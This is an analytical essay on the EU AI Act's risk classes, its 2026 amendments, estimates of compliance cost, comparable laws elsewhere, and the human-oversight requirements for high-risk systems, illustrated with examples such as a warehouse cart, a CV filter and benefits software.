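In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments adopted the precautionary principle for the environment, agreeing that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective protective measures. EU law has since extended the principle to health and product safety, and the European Parliament has called for it to guide the regulation of AI. Fraser and Bello y Villarino think that ALARP, the standard of reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable", can satisfy the principle if regulators meet two conditions. They must resolve doubts in favour of safety, and they must let the disproportion factor,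 the ratio of cost to benefit above which a safety measure is not required, rise steeply with the size of the risk. Fraser and Bello y Villarino consider this approach well suited to AI, which brings some unlikely but very grave dangers.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the best-known critic of the precautionary principle, argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that its strong form rules out every option, because precautions create risks too. Suppose the warehouse carts replaced forklift trucks that injured 25 people a year. Each year that the carts were kept out as a precaution, until somebody proved them safe, would lead to 15 more injuries than using them.

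Sunstein's argument is convincing against a rule that bans anything with an uncertain risk. It is weaker against the milder principle that European institutions say they follow. Under the Commission's guidance of 2000, precautions should be proportionate, take account of the advantages and disadvantages of acting and of not acting, and change as the science does. It also matters whether a mistake can be corrected. The company can withdraw its carts next week if they turn out worse than forklifts, so it can reasonably try them in one warehouse. The case for waiting is much stronger if the first failure could kill thousands of people.

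### Who sets the limit?

The company pays for the sensor, but it is the workers who get hurt without it. The Commission's guidance of 2000 calls the choice of an acceptable level of risk for society "an eminently political responsibility", but under the AI Act the provider makes that choice first, usually without an outside check before the product goes on sale. As an example of what may result, Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite Google's announcement in 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted in AI, openly to keep up with OpenAI. They allow that the old level may have been too cautious, but the need to compete with a rival doesn't show how much risk the public should accept.

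Regulators and courts can review the provider's decision later. Göhsl worries that they will be too harsh, because accidents tend to seem predictable afterwards. To protect careful providers from this hindsight, he proposes borrowing a rule from company law, under which judges ask whether directors decided in good faith and on enough information, not whether the decision turned out well. But pedestrians have no control over the maker of a robotaxi, whereas shareholders choose to invest in a company and can vote out its directors. The rule could also protect a provider that made a bad decision but documented it thoroughly.

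Giving the people at risk a say beforehand is the more direct remedy, though they may disagree among themselves. Warehouse workers who fear for their jobs may accept more danger than those who load the carts. British employers already have to consult their workers about safety, so the company would know whom to ask. But the applicants a hiring tool will reject next year don't yet know they are affected. The draft European standard uses the term "proxies" for those who might speak for such people, including charities, advocacy groups and independent experts. Many of these groups lack the money and staff to take part. Fraser and Bello y Villarino report that the same shortage keeps them out of the committees that write the standards, and support proposals for public funding.

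## How do laws match duties to the level of risk?

The EU's AI Act lets providers decide how much risk is acceptable, but it determines which providers have to make that judgement. It sorts AI systems into four classes and attaches the most duties to the uses that legislators considered most dangerous. A company that sells a spam filter has almost no duties, while one that sells software for ranking job applicants will have to manage its risks, document them and register the product. The Act bans the sale of systems for scoring citizens' social behaviour.

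### The four classes

| Class | Examples | Main duties | Start date | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring, emotion recognition at work | Nobody may sell or use the system for this | 2 February 2025 | €35m or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| High-risk | CV sorting, exam marking, robot-assisted surgery | Risk management, testing, documentation, human oversight, monitoring | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | €15m or 3% |
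| Transparency duties | Chatbots, deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with AI or looking at its output | 2 August 2026 | €15m or 3% |
| Everything else | Spam filters, video games | None specific to the class | n/a | n/a |

A large company can be fined up to the higher of the two amounts. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview of the law, lists nine banned practices. They include harmful manipulation, scraping the internet for faces to build recognition databases, and, with narrow exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. The newest ban, on intimate images, applies from 2 December 2026.

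Every provider and deployer must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, whatever the risk class of its systems. The law firm CMS is therefore nearly right, but not completely, when it describes the lowest class as free of any regulatory intervention.

Providers of high-risk systems have the most duties. Besides the risk management that Article 9 requires, they must check their training data for errors and bias, write technical documentation, and build the system so that it keeps logs and people can oversee it. They must give deployers instructions and make the system accurate and hard to attack. They also need a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and correcting their products. Deployers must follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight and keep the logs. Public bodies and some private deployers, such as banks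 that score borrowers, must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights.

The classes apply to uses, so the same technology can fall into several. A camera that guesses people's emotions is high-risk in a shop but illegal in an office, unless the office uses it for a medical or safety purpose. Duties can also add up. A chatbot that interviews job applicants must meet the high-risk requirements and also tell applicants that it is a machine.

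### How a system becomes high-risk

A system can be classed as high-risk through product safety law or through a list of uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out two conditions for the product route. First, the system must be a product covered by certain EU safety laws, including those on machinery, toys, lifts, medical devices, cars and aircraft, or a safety component of such a product. Second, the product must be of a kind that has to pass an outside body's check before sale.

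The list, in Annex III of the Act, covers particular uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. Providers of listed systems may check their own compliance, except for some biometric systems, which an outside body must check.

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it doesn't materially influence a decision. The system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, detect departures from earlier decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepare for an assessment. Software that flags exams a teacher marked more harshly than usual could qualify. A system never qualifies if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their reliability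 or performance at work.

The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies. It must write down its reasons, show them to an authority on request and register the system in a public EU database. In 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement, as Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* explains, but the final law kept it and shortened the form. Without registration, outsiders could not easily find out which companies had exempted themselves.

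The Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, took comments until 23 June. The guidelines aren't binding, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard considers the draft a strong indication of how the Commission will approach classification, and national authorities are expected to follow it.

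### A cart, a CV filter and a companion

| | Warehouse cart's collision camera | CV filter | Companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the Act ban the use? | No | No | Only if it manipulates or exploits people in ways likely to cause significant harm |
| Is it a regulated product or a safety component of one? | Yes, of machinery | No | No, unless it is in a toy, for example |
| Is the use on the list? | No | Yes, under employment | No, unless it reads emotions from a voice or face |
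| Can the provider use the exemption? | No, it covers only listed uses | No, the filter profiles people | It doesn't need to |
| Class | Probably high-risk | High-risk | Transparency duties |

A plain laser scanner that stops a self-driving cart follows a fixed rule, so it isn't an AI system and the Act doesn't cover it. A camera with a neural network that has learned to recognise people is an AI system. It is also a safety component, because its provider intends it to prevent injuries, and the European Commission's examples of safety components include AI that triggers a "safe stop". EU machinery law requires an outside check of safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". A manufacturer might argue that a network doesn't evolve if it stops learning before sale, which is why the table includes the word "probably".

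Software can also be a safety component even if nobody designed it for safety. The Act's definition includes any component whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. In the Commission's example, AI that makes a gas boiler burn fuel more efficiently is a safety component if its failure could cause an explosion or produce carbon monoxide. AI that only plans when to heat the house is not, because its failure would just leave the house cold or raise the heating bill. By the same reasoning, the software that steers the cart is a safety component, but the software that decides when to recharge it is not.

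The CV filter is covered because the list includes software that analyses and filters job applications. Its provider can't use the exemption, even though a recruiter makes the final choice, because a filter that scores applicants' suitability is profiling them. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* concludes from the draft guidelines that the exemption offers employers limited relief, and that a system is likely to be high-risk if it materially influences a decision about someone's career. This seems right, because if a recruiter reads only the filter's top 20 CVs out of 500, the filter has in effect rejected the other 480 people. A tool that only converts CVs to a common layout could probably be exempt.

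Under the draft guidelines, if a provider presents a general-purpose assistant as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the assistant's intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertisements show the assistant performing one, such as sorting CVs.

The high-risk duties mostly don't apply to companion chatbots. No area on the list covers friendship or emotional support, and the Act's definition of emotion recognition requires biometric data, such as a voice or a face. A companion that infers from a user's tone of voice that they are miserable is therefore high-risk, but one that infers it from typed messages isn't. Under the class rules, the provider of the text version has to tell users that they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. It doesn't have to look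 for foreseeable misuse or report serious incidents, even though the American lawsuits over chatbots and suicide concern products of this kind. The developer of the underlying model may have separate duties.

### The 2026 amendments

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which came into force on 27 July 2026, delayed the start of the high-risk duties for listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Legislators said they did this mainly because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, as were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. They thought keeping the old date would raise costs without good reason.

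The delay may last much longer for some products. The high-risk rules don't apply to a system already on the market when they take effect, unless its design later changes significantly. According to the regulation's introductory text, this exemption covers a whole type and model. If a company sells one copy of a CV filter in November 2027, it can keep selling identical copies for years without meeting the high-risk duties. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but private employers' systems have no such deadline. Companies thus have a reason to launch early and then avoid major changes, including some that would make their products safer, though in practice few can leave their software unchanged for long.

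Legislators also rewrote the law's definition of a safety component because they feared that the old wording covered too many systems. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property. Systems used solely for purposes such as convenience or efficiency don't count. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) calls the new test narrower, but notes that systems whose failure would endanger health or safety still qualify. That limits how much a provider can gain by describing its product differently. Calling the boiler software an energy saver, for example, wouldn't exempt it if its failure would endanger health or safety.

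Legislators made a larger change for machinery, moving it to the part of the Act that already contained cars and aircraft, where the Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The cart's camera can therefore be high-risk under the AI Act while its maker's duties come from the Machinery Regulation. Legislators wanted to spare manufacturers overlapping rules, but they also required a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. Nobody can check whether the new requirements provide it until the Commission has written them. For other products, such as lifts and medical devices, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to decide where existing safety law protects people well enough to replace particular AI Act duties.

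Mid-sized companies now get some of the relief that small ones already had. According to Orrick, a company qualifies if it has fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150m or a balance sheet of up to €129m. These companies may use simpler documentation, and their maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties is now the lower of the two fines. For a company with a turnover of €100m, the maximum falls from €15m to €3m. The change does not apply to fines for prohibited practices.

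Digital rights groups opposed the amendments. In *AI Omnibus deal*, EDRi urged lawmakers to reject them as a rollback of safeguards, and objected that amendments presented as technical simplification also contained new bans. By contrast, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), welcomes the ban on intimate images but calls most of the other changes cosmetic, because a later date doesn't solve the problems in the Act's design.

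### Missing standards and missing inspectors

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are still writing the main harmonised standards, which providers could follow to be presumed compliant. They have drafted one standard on risk management and another, *prEN 18286*, on quality management, including a company's strategy for complying with regulations and who is responsible for what.

Raposo warns that providers that couldn't comply because a standard was missing may still be waiting for it when the new deadline arrives. She also doubts that the standards will be very useful, because they have to cover fields as different as healthcare, policing and education. The 2026 law requires the Commission to request standards that cover the AI Act and product safety law together, which might help makers of lifts more than makers of software that screens CVs.

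Late standards only partly excuse the delay. Laura Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, points out that standards are voluntary and that companies can show compliance in other ways. She considers the member states' delays more important, since the Act can't work without national authorities to enforce it. Notified bodies, the organisations that EU countries authorise to carry out outside checks, are also in short supply. The Commission's advisers reported an extreme shortage of qualified ones in 2021, and Raposo still finds them scarce in 2026. Under the new law, bodies that already inspect regulated products and meet certain conditions can check AI in those products for 18 months before they need a separate designation, which saves paperwork but doesn't train more inspectors.

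### What compliance costs

Most arguments about cost go back to one study, which the Commission ordered while drafting the Act. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, listed the work each requirement would involve for a typical AI product that costs €170,000 to develop, then estimated the cost of that work using a model from Germany's statistical office.

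| Requirement | Estimated cost per product |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total is about 17 per cent of the development cost. Companies would do some of this work without a law and get better at it with practice, so Renda and colleagues expected the total to fall by around 36 per cent, to roughly €18,700, by 2025. An outside check would add €16,800 to €23,000. For the whole industry, they estimated a cost of between €1.6bn and €3.3bn in 2025, assuming that one AI product in ten was high-risk.

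A new quality management system would cost far more, at €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. Published estimates differ so much because some include this cost. Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, put the cost to a small business at up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, about the same as the study's highest set-up cost plus one year's maintenance (€401,400). According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff called it "misleading" to include quality management, because most companies that make AI already have such a system.

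The think tank CEPS (2021) also rejected Mueller's figure as too high, but it was hardly neutral, having led the Commission's study. The Commission's own estimates were lower still. Its *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* gives €6,000 to €7,000 per application to comply, €5,000 to €8,000 in recurring costs and €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The Commission's internal scrutiny board gave an early version of the assessment a negative opinion. Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?*, explain that the Commission left out some categories of cost that its advisers had counted, so the assessment and the advisers' study are best treated as separate sources.

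The right estimate depends largely on the company. A maker of medical devices already has a quality management system and can extend it. A start-up with one CV filter may have to spend more on building such a system than it spent developing the filter, while a company with ten products can spread the cost across them. The 2026 amendments extend a simplified version of the duty to all small and medium-sized firms, which should help in the worst cases. All of these estimates predate the final Act and leave something out. Renda and colleagues, for example, excluded outside legal advice and called their own exercise tentative.

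### How other laws scale duties

| Law or guidance | Whom it addresses | What brings stricter treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | States that ratify it | How severe and how probable the harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law is |
| US federal rules for "high-impact" AI (2025) | Federal agencies that use AI | AI output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on rights or safety |
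| Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024 | Developers and deployers | AI is a substantial factor in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans or housing |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act (in force since January 2026) | Companies that develop AI or offer it in products and services | A listed field of use and a significant effect on life, safety or basic rights |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (2025) | Developers and users, as guidance | The setting, how capable the system is and how widely people use it |

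The convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, leaves the most detail for each country to work out. It requires governments to match their measures to the severity and probability of harm but doesn't define risk classes.

The American rules come from the White House budget office and apply to government agencies, not to companies selling to other customers. They gave agencies a year to test their high-impact systems, assess the effects, train operators and offer people a way to appeal, or stop using the systems. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing. Under these rules, a system's influence on a decision matters more than the field it is used in, so a CV filter might fall outside them if a federal agency only glances at its results.

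Colorado's 2024 law required reasonable care to protect people from discrimination, which would have covered the CV filter but not the cart or the companion. Legislators postponed the law in 2025, before it took effect, while businesses pressed for a less strict version.

South Korea's law is the closest to the EU's, with a list that includes hiring, loans, healthcare and energy. But a system on the list counts only if its effect is significant, and a company that is unsure can ask the science ministry to confirm whether its system qualifies. Fines are capped at 30 million won (about €18,000), which is tiny by European standards. China's framework isn't binding, but unlike the EU's list, it considers how many people use a system. A companion chatbot with 50 million users would deserve more attention under this framework than one with 500.

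Other governments have tried finer scales. Germany's Data Ethics Commission proposed five levels, with a full or partial ban at the highest level. Canada's government has its departments fill in a long questionnaire about each automated decision system. The answers produce a score that determines the system's level, and at the higher levels a person has to make the final decision.

### Do the classes follow the risk?

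Critics objected to the EU's risk classes before the Act existed. When the Commission consulted the public on its plans in 2020, at least 74 of 408 position papers described the definition of "high-risk" as unclear or in need of improvement, and many criticized the division into high and low risk as too simple.

*Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ebers, 2024) argues that the EU AI Act decides in advance which uses are typically dangerous, instead of assessing how dangerous a particular system is. Systems outside the listed uses face few duties or none. Tools that remove duplicates from a dataset or polish its language can be classed as high-risk because of where they are used, and their providers then have to show that the exemption applies. A robot that talks to elderly people in care every day may fall outside the high-risk class, although it could affect their mental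 health.

Some of his other examples are weaker. He mentions that the high-risk duties don't apply to self-driving cars and drones, but those have their own safety laws, and the EU has little power over the military robots he also lists. The care robot and the companion chatbot are the hard cases, because the duty to look for risks starts only after a system is classed as high-risk.

Ebers also criticises the evidence behind the list. The Commission relied heavily on consultations and admitted that "robust and representative evidence" of harm from AI was scarce. He concludes that the categories are a political compromise and "largely arbitrary". The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include large technology companies, supported his paper, although he says that the research was independent. He is right about the evidence, but its scarcity also weakens his alternative,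 because regulators can't reliably sort systems by measured risk without good data on how often AI systems cause harm.

Measuring risk is also a practical problem, because somebody has to assess a CV filter's risk to find out whether the filter is dangerous enough to need a risk assessment. A provider that does this itself has a strong incentive to find that the risk is low. If an outside body does it, every provider has to pay, including those whose products turn out to be harmless.

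The 2021 estimates allow a rough comparison between a fixed high-risk class and individual assessment. Suppose an individual assessment costs €20,000, about the price of an outside check, and the high-risk duties cost €29,277. With a fixed class, every provider in the field pays €29,277. With individual assessment, every provider pays €20,000, and only those with dangerous systems pay another €29,277. If h is the share of harmless systems, individual assessment is cheaper only when 20,000 < 29,277h, or when more than 68 per cent of the systems are harmless. A list that legislators drew up with any care should include a smaller share of harmless systems than that. The calculation excludes the cost of a new quality management system, which would favour individual assessment if included. It also excludes dangerous systems outside the field, which a fixed list misses completely.

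A fixed class is also hard to dispute. The provider of a CV filter, a rejected applicant or a journalist can read the list and quickly see that the product is probably on it. Under the British approach to workplace risk, by contrast, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of three can change the outcome. Article 6(3) gives up some of the certainty of a fixed list to exempt harmless tools, but it does not exempt systems that profile people, which keeps the exemption from covering most of the class.

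Human rights lawyers have a different objection, which applies to any law that scales duties to risk. *The Pitfalls of the European Union’s Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* argues that the Act protects people less effectively than a law built on individual rights, such as the EU's data protection law. Ebers agrees that rights violations are hard to grade by degree, since an employer either discriminated unlawfully or did not. Yet he also wants regulators to weigh a system's benefits against its risks, as EU medical device law does. In the case of the CV filter, that would make the problem worse, because the provider could argue that faster hiring outweighs a small amount of discrimination.

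The strongest complaint is therefore about what the list leaves out. The Commission reviews the list every year and can add uses to it, but only within the eight existing areas. It could add another kind of hiring software, but if companion chatbots didn't fit one of those areas, Parliament and the member states would have to change the law to add them. They can do this quickly when they want to. The 2026 amendments took less than eight months from proposal to adoption and included the ban on intimate images, which the Commission hadn't proposed. California has a law for companion chatbots. Since January 2026, it has required operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators must also remind users they know to be children, at least every three hours, that they should take a break and are not talking to a person.

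## What powers must a human reviewer have?

Systems classed as high-risk must have human oversight, but a person can be involved in a decision without having any real control over it. An official who signs whatever a computer proposes is involved, but lacks the control of one who reads the file, changes the result and switches the computer off when it goes wrong.

### In the loop, on the loop and in command

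The EU's expert group distinguished between a human in the loop, on the loop and in command. A human in the loop can intervene in every decision, but the group thought this was neither possible nor desirable in many cases. A human in command also considers the system's wider economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and can decide whether to use it in a particular situation and how much discretion staff have.

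A city that uses software to assess applications for family aid probably needs three kinds of human oversight. An official who approves each award is in the loop. A supervisor who watches for a sudden rise in refusals is on the loop. The head of the welfare department, who decides that the software will never assess homeless applicants, is in command.

Later writers use the terms differently. In its non-binding guide to the AI Act, AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, says a person in the loop checks an action before it takes effect, while a person on the loop can reverse it afterwards. AESIA says somebody must always be in command, and usually recommends a person in the loop as well for high-risk systems. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, instead treat command as the strictest of three levels and reserve it for the highest risks. Their example is a loan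 officer who approves or overrides each recommendation and can also pause the whole system if it shows bias.

AESIA's version is more practical. In most banks, only a manager who doesn't check loans can withdraw the model. A bank that treats command as a stricter form of review might appoint just the loan checker or just the manager and think it had covered both jobs.

### Less oversight, more testing

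The expert group also said that, other things being equal, the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more extensive its testing and the stricter its governance must be. AESIA repeats this rule almost word for word. Neither gives a formula, but a simple one shows how much difference a reviewer can make.

Suppose the city accepts at most one wrong award in 10,000, and call this limit r. If e is the software's error rate and c is the share of errors the official catches, wrong awards reach families at a rate of e(1 − c). This rate is below r only if e is below r/(1 − c). By the 3/n rule, the provider then needs about 3(1 − c)/r test cases without an error.

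| Share of errors the official catches | Highest error rate the software may have | Error-free test cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 20% | 1 in 8,000 | 24,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 |
| 80% | 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 |
| 95% | 1 in 500 | 1,500 |

Guessing c is dangerous. If the provider assumes that officials catch 80 per cent of errors, it stops testing after 6,000 cases without an error. If they actually catch only 20 per cent, software that passed this test could produce one wrong award in 2,500, four times the limit.

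To measure c, AESIA suggests that the provider build in a "forced error" mode that makes deliberate mistakes, such as proposing an amount of aid out of line with a family's income. The deployer then checks whether officials notice. AESIA would allow this only in test environments, because a deliberate mistake in a live system could become a real one. Officials who know they are being tested are probably more alert than usual, so the result is best treated as an upper limit on c.

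### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act sets the rules on human oversight, which will apply along with the other high-risk duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks from both intended use and foreseeable misuse, especially risks that remain despite the Act's other requirements. A provider therefore can't neglect its software's accuracy on the grounds that an official will catch the mistakes.

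Oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Software that pays out aid by itself needs stronger oversight than software that only proposes an amount. The same software may need more oversight after a factory closes and thousands of unusual claims arrive at once.

The provider identifies oversight measures before sale. It builds some into the system where technically feasible, such as a control that pauses all new decisions. It can leave others to the deployer, such as having the city hire a second official to check refusals. It may rely on either kind or both. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

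Article 14(4) lists five things that the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean for the aid official |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Knows that the provider hardly tested it on self-employed applicants, and can see when refusals jump |
| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking | Has practised on cases with planted errors |
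| Interpret the output correctly | Knows that a score of 87 is a ranking and not an 87 per cent chance of hardship |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Can assess a family by hand, change an amount and undo yesterday's refusal |
| Intervene, or halt the system in a safe state | Can stop the software without stopping aid that families already receive |

The second ability is the hardest to guarantee, since a provider can warn officials about automation bias but can't keep them alert. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, adds that outsiders can't see whether a reviewer would overrule a wrong result. A regulator can check that a company assigned and trained a reviewer, but that is weak evidence. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, argues that a provider can credibly certify the ability only by promising to pay if its human backup fails. That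 may be too pessimistic, because a regulator could also examine results from tests with planted errors.

The 2026 amendments did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26. The Commission may limit some duties, including those in Article 14 but not those in Article 26, where product safety law already protects people equally well.

The amendments did soften the Act's general duty on AI literacy, the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly. Providers and deployers previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate. Under the European Union's new Article 4, they must take measures to help staff develop AI literacy, but need not guarantee "any specific level" in any individual. Legislators said the stricter duty didn't suit every company and burdened small ones in particular.

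For high-risk systems, Article 26 will make up for much of this by requiring competent overseers. But the literacy duty has applied since February 2025, and no deployer has to follow Article 26 until December 2027. Until then, a city that shows its officials a one-hour video may have met the AI Act's only current requirement on what they know.

### Two people for a face match

Article 14 sets a minimum number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification systems. These systems identify people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other biometric data with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

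A passport gate that compares a traveller's face with the photo on the passport's chip isn't covered, because it only checks that the traveller is who they claim to be. If the gate also searches a criminal database for the same face, that search counts as remote identification under the European Commission's draft guidelines.

The word "separately" matters because a second checker catches more false matches when neither checker influences the other. Suppose each wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both confirm only one false match in 100. If the second checker sees the first one's answer and goes along with it, the figure stays close to one in ten. Even separate checkers may make the same mistake when they look at the same blurred picture. Adding a second checker also means that more true matches are rejected. If each wrongly rejects one true match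 in ten, and their mistakes are independent, the pair loses 19 per cent of true matches.

Sharing a task can also weaken each person's sense of responsibility. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) applied a template for planning oversight to a hiring system and found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the problem to the other. Having each checker record a separate answer should reduce that risk, because each has to commit to one.

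The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A supermarket searching for banned shoplifters would therefore need two people to check a match, while the police might need only one, even though they could detain an innocent person over a mistaken match. The exception makes sense when officers looking for a missing child have seconds to act, but it is harder to defend when they have a week to study a recording.

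### Powers beyond a single decision

In its principle on safety, the OECD calls for powers to override, repair and retire a system. Different people usually hold these powers. The aid official can override a refusal, but only the provider can repair the software, and only the head of the department can retire it.

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight in a similar way. In their medical example, a radiologist corrects the AI's report on one patient, a designer watches many reports for signs that the model is getting worse and retrains it if necessary, and a compliance officer can insist on retraining. Gaube and colleagues also want these people to share information. Otherwise, an official might correct the same mistake repeatedly without the provider ever hearing about it, and a colleague might miss the mistake.

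Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

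Guidance from European data protection authorities says a human reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. An organisation therefore can't avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having a clerk approve every result as a formality. In December 2023, the European Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The score can therefore fall under the rule even when a bank clerk handles the final step.

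### When the reviewer is there only in name

A reviewer can try hard and still be unable to prevent harm. Gaube and colleagues list what an overseer needs: relevant information that arrives in time, a realistic chance of noticing it, the knowledge to interpret it, permission and skill to act, and an action that will still work. If any of these is missing, the organisation has created an "illusion of human control", in which someone is responsible for harm they could not have prevented. Kandikatla and Radeljić note that other researchers call this person's position the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact.

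Adding a reviewer also does little to change a system's legal class. Bauer summarises the European Commission's draft guidelines as saying that a system stays high-risk if its reviewer cannot in fact overturn the output. The draft itself is stricter, stating that human involvement "has no effect" on whether a use on the Act's list is high-risk, because the class depends on what the system is for. By that reasoning, even a reviewer with full power to overturn the output doesn't change the class. The reviewer's role can matter only indirectly, by helping a provider show that its system does a narrow or preparatory task and so qualifies for the exemption in Article 6(3).

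In one of the draft's examples on public benefits, software flags sickness-benefit claims for possible fraud, and a case handler then investigates. The software is high-risk even though it doesn't refuse claims, because a flag can lead to delay or suspension. In another example, a chatbot answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular claim. The handler makes the decision and remains responsible for it, but the chatbot is still high-risk because its answers influence the result. A chatbot that only looks up facts, such as the applicant's age, can be exempt if the handler has to review what it provides.

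The draft also describes what a "proper" review involves when software compares finished decisions with earlier ones. The software's result may lead to a change only after a person has carried out a meaningful and comprehensive review that considers both that result and the grounds for the original decision. The Commission wrote this for one narrow exemption, but it would be a reasonable test for reviewers elsewhere.

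None of this is final: in early September 2026, the European Commission's web page for the draft, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, still described formal adoption as a future step. The Commission had extended the deadline for comments from 23 June to 23 July. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a software company's guide, reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year, but SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's commentary, says there is no formal timetable. The Commission also plans separate guidelines on the duties themselves, according to its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026). Those would be a better place to explain how much power Article 14 gives an overseer.

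### Risk, speed and reversibility

The Act's word "commensurate" leaves open how to choose between a check before every action and occasional monitoring. To make this choice, Kandikatla and Radeljić rate a system on how much its output influences a decision and how serious a wrong decision would be, taking into account how likely the error is and whether anyone would detect it in time.

Software for bank loans rates high on both influence and consequences, so a person must be in command. Software that predicts which students will drop out has high influence and medium consequences, so a counsellor reviews each prediction before acting on it. Software that schedules clinic appointments has medium influence and low consequences, so staff only monitor it.

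The method is easy to use, but neither scale measures how quickly harm occurs or whether anyone can undo it. This leads Kandikatla and Radeljić to the strange conclusion that the high stakes of collision avoidance in self-driving cars require a person to confirm or control it, although they acknowledge elsewhere that review causes delays in emergencies.

AESIA's guide has a similar weakness. It has a doctor validate each dose from a smart insulin pump before the patient receives it. That works if the system proposes a new dose every few days. But many modern pumps adjust the flow of insulin every five minutes, and no doctor could approve each change.

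Gaube and colleagues ask whether an intervention is feasible in the time available. However much authority reviewers have, they can't prevent irreversible harm if it happens before they can notice the problem, decide what to do and act. Cruise's remote staff were in this position, because the robotaxi was already moving again when they connected to it. In such cases, design and testing have to provide the protection, though people still need the power to change or withdraw the system afterwards.

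If t is shorter than h, a person can review the output before or after it takes effect. The choice depends on how bad the harm would be before a later review and what would be lost by waiting for an earlier one.

| | Spam filter | Benefits decision | Emergency brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before irreversible harm | Usually days | Days or weeks | About a second |
| Can somebody undo a mistake? | Yes, if the filter keeps the message | Only partly | No |
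| Review before the action | None | An official checks each case | None |
| Review after the action | Users look in the spam folder | Appeals and checks for patterns | Engineers study the records |

An office that receives 10,000 messages a day would need almost 28 hours of staff time to check each one for ten seconds, which would defeat the purpose of a spam filter. Users can instead retrieve a message from the spam folder and mark its sender as safe, and an administrator can loosen the filter or turn it off. If the filter deletes messages at once, nobody can correct its mistakes, and a lost letter about a court date could do serious harm. Keeping suspicious messages for 30 days gives users more time to recover them and costs almost nothing.

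In one of AESIA's examples, software proposes how much aid a family should receive. AESIA wants an official to validate each amount, because the decision matters so much and the office doesn't have to make it within seconds. The official needs the family's economic and social information as well as the software's proposal. AESIA also wants the system to record the proposal and the official's final decision, so that a supervisor can see how often they differ.

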